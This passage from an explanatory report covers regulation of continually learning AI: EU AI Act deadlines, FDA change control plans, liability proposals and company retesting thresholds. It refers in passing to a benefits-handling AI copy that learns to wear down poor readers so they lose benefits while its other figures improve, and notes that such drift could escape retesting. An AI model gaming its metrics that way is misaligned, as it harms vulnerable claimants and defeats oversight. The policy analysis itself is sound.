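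None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, including benefits, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Some copies used for benefits could therefore learn for a year before the rules on learning systems apply to them.

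### Medical software with a change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical software, with more detail and an outside reviewer. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes need a new application.

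A company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The guidance also covers changes the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another, so it already allows for copies that diverge, within limits.

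The plans work because the changes are few and specific, and a company can test each one against a clear medical result. A general assistant learns thousands of small things that nobody could list beforehand. A ministry could still adapt the method by listing what must not change, such as the share of poor readers who lose their benefits. That would weaken the premise that harm looks like success, because a copy could no longer improve its other figures by raising that share.

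### Who answers for a copy's mistakes?

Outside medicine, lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, as in the AI Act and California's SB 53. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare analysis, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use, and that there could eventually be at least as many models as users. Some lawyers prefer rules about how AI companies behave, but those would also be less effective if the important changes happen after a model has left the company. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies or to restrict how developers let their models change. Monitoring would threaten privacy, since a copy used in a hospital may have learned many facts about patients.

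Liability is hard to assign when a model keeps learning after release. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to notice or prevent it. With frozen models, the AI company is the obvious target for regulation because it usually has both the expertise and the control, but continual learning gives some of that control to people without the expertise.

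Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer writing in Mint, would require developers to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once developers had done so, customers who let a model learn would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. He compares AI to electricity, where the power company is responsible up to the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring.

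Strict liability would give customers a strong reason to check their copies and pay for repairs before the bill grew. It would also have put pressure on the minister in the benefits story. But the comparison with electricity is weak, because a household can hire an electrician to inspect its wiring, while a law firm can't hire anyone who could reliably say what its copy's weights have learned. Strict liability seems fairer for copies that store what they learn in readable notes, which a customer can inspect.

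The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can remain liable for faults that appear after the sale if the software is still under its control. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a family losing its rent support.

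### When do AI companies promise to retest?

The leading companies' safety frameworks have mostly tied retesting to the development of new models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective training compute (which also counts better methods) had grown fourfold or six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds.

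The time limits come closest to fitting a model that keeps learning, but they suit slow development. A model that updates every five hours would go through about 880 versions in six months. The compute limits would rarely apply, because one customer's copy gets very little training beyond what the original had.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to update their safety reports when a model's abilities or tendencies change materially, for instance through further training, and at least every six months for their most capable models. A company could reasonably read this as covering continual learning, but the code sets no threshold for how many customers' copies must change before the model itself counts as changed.

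All these commitments focus on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. A copy that handles benefits claims could learn to wear down people who struggle to read without getting closer to any of those thresholds, so it could keep learning for years without triggering a retest.
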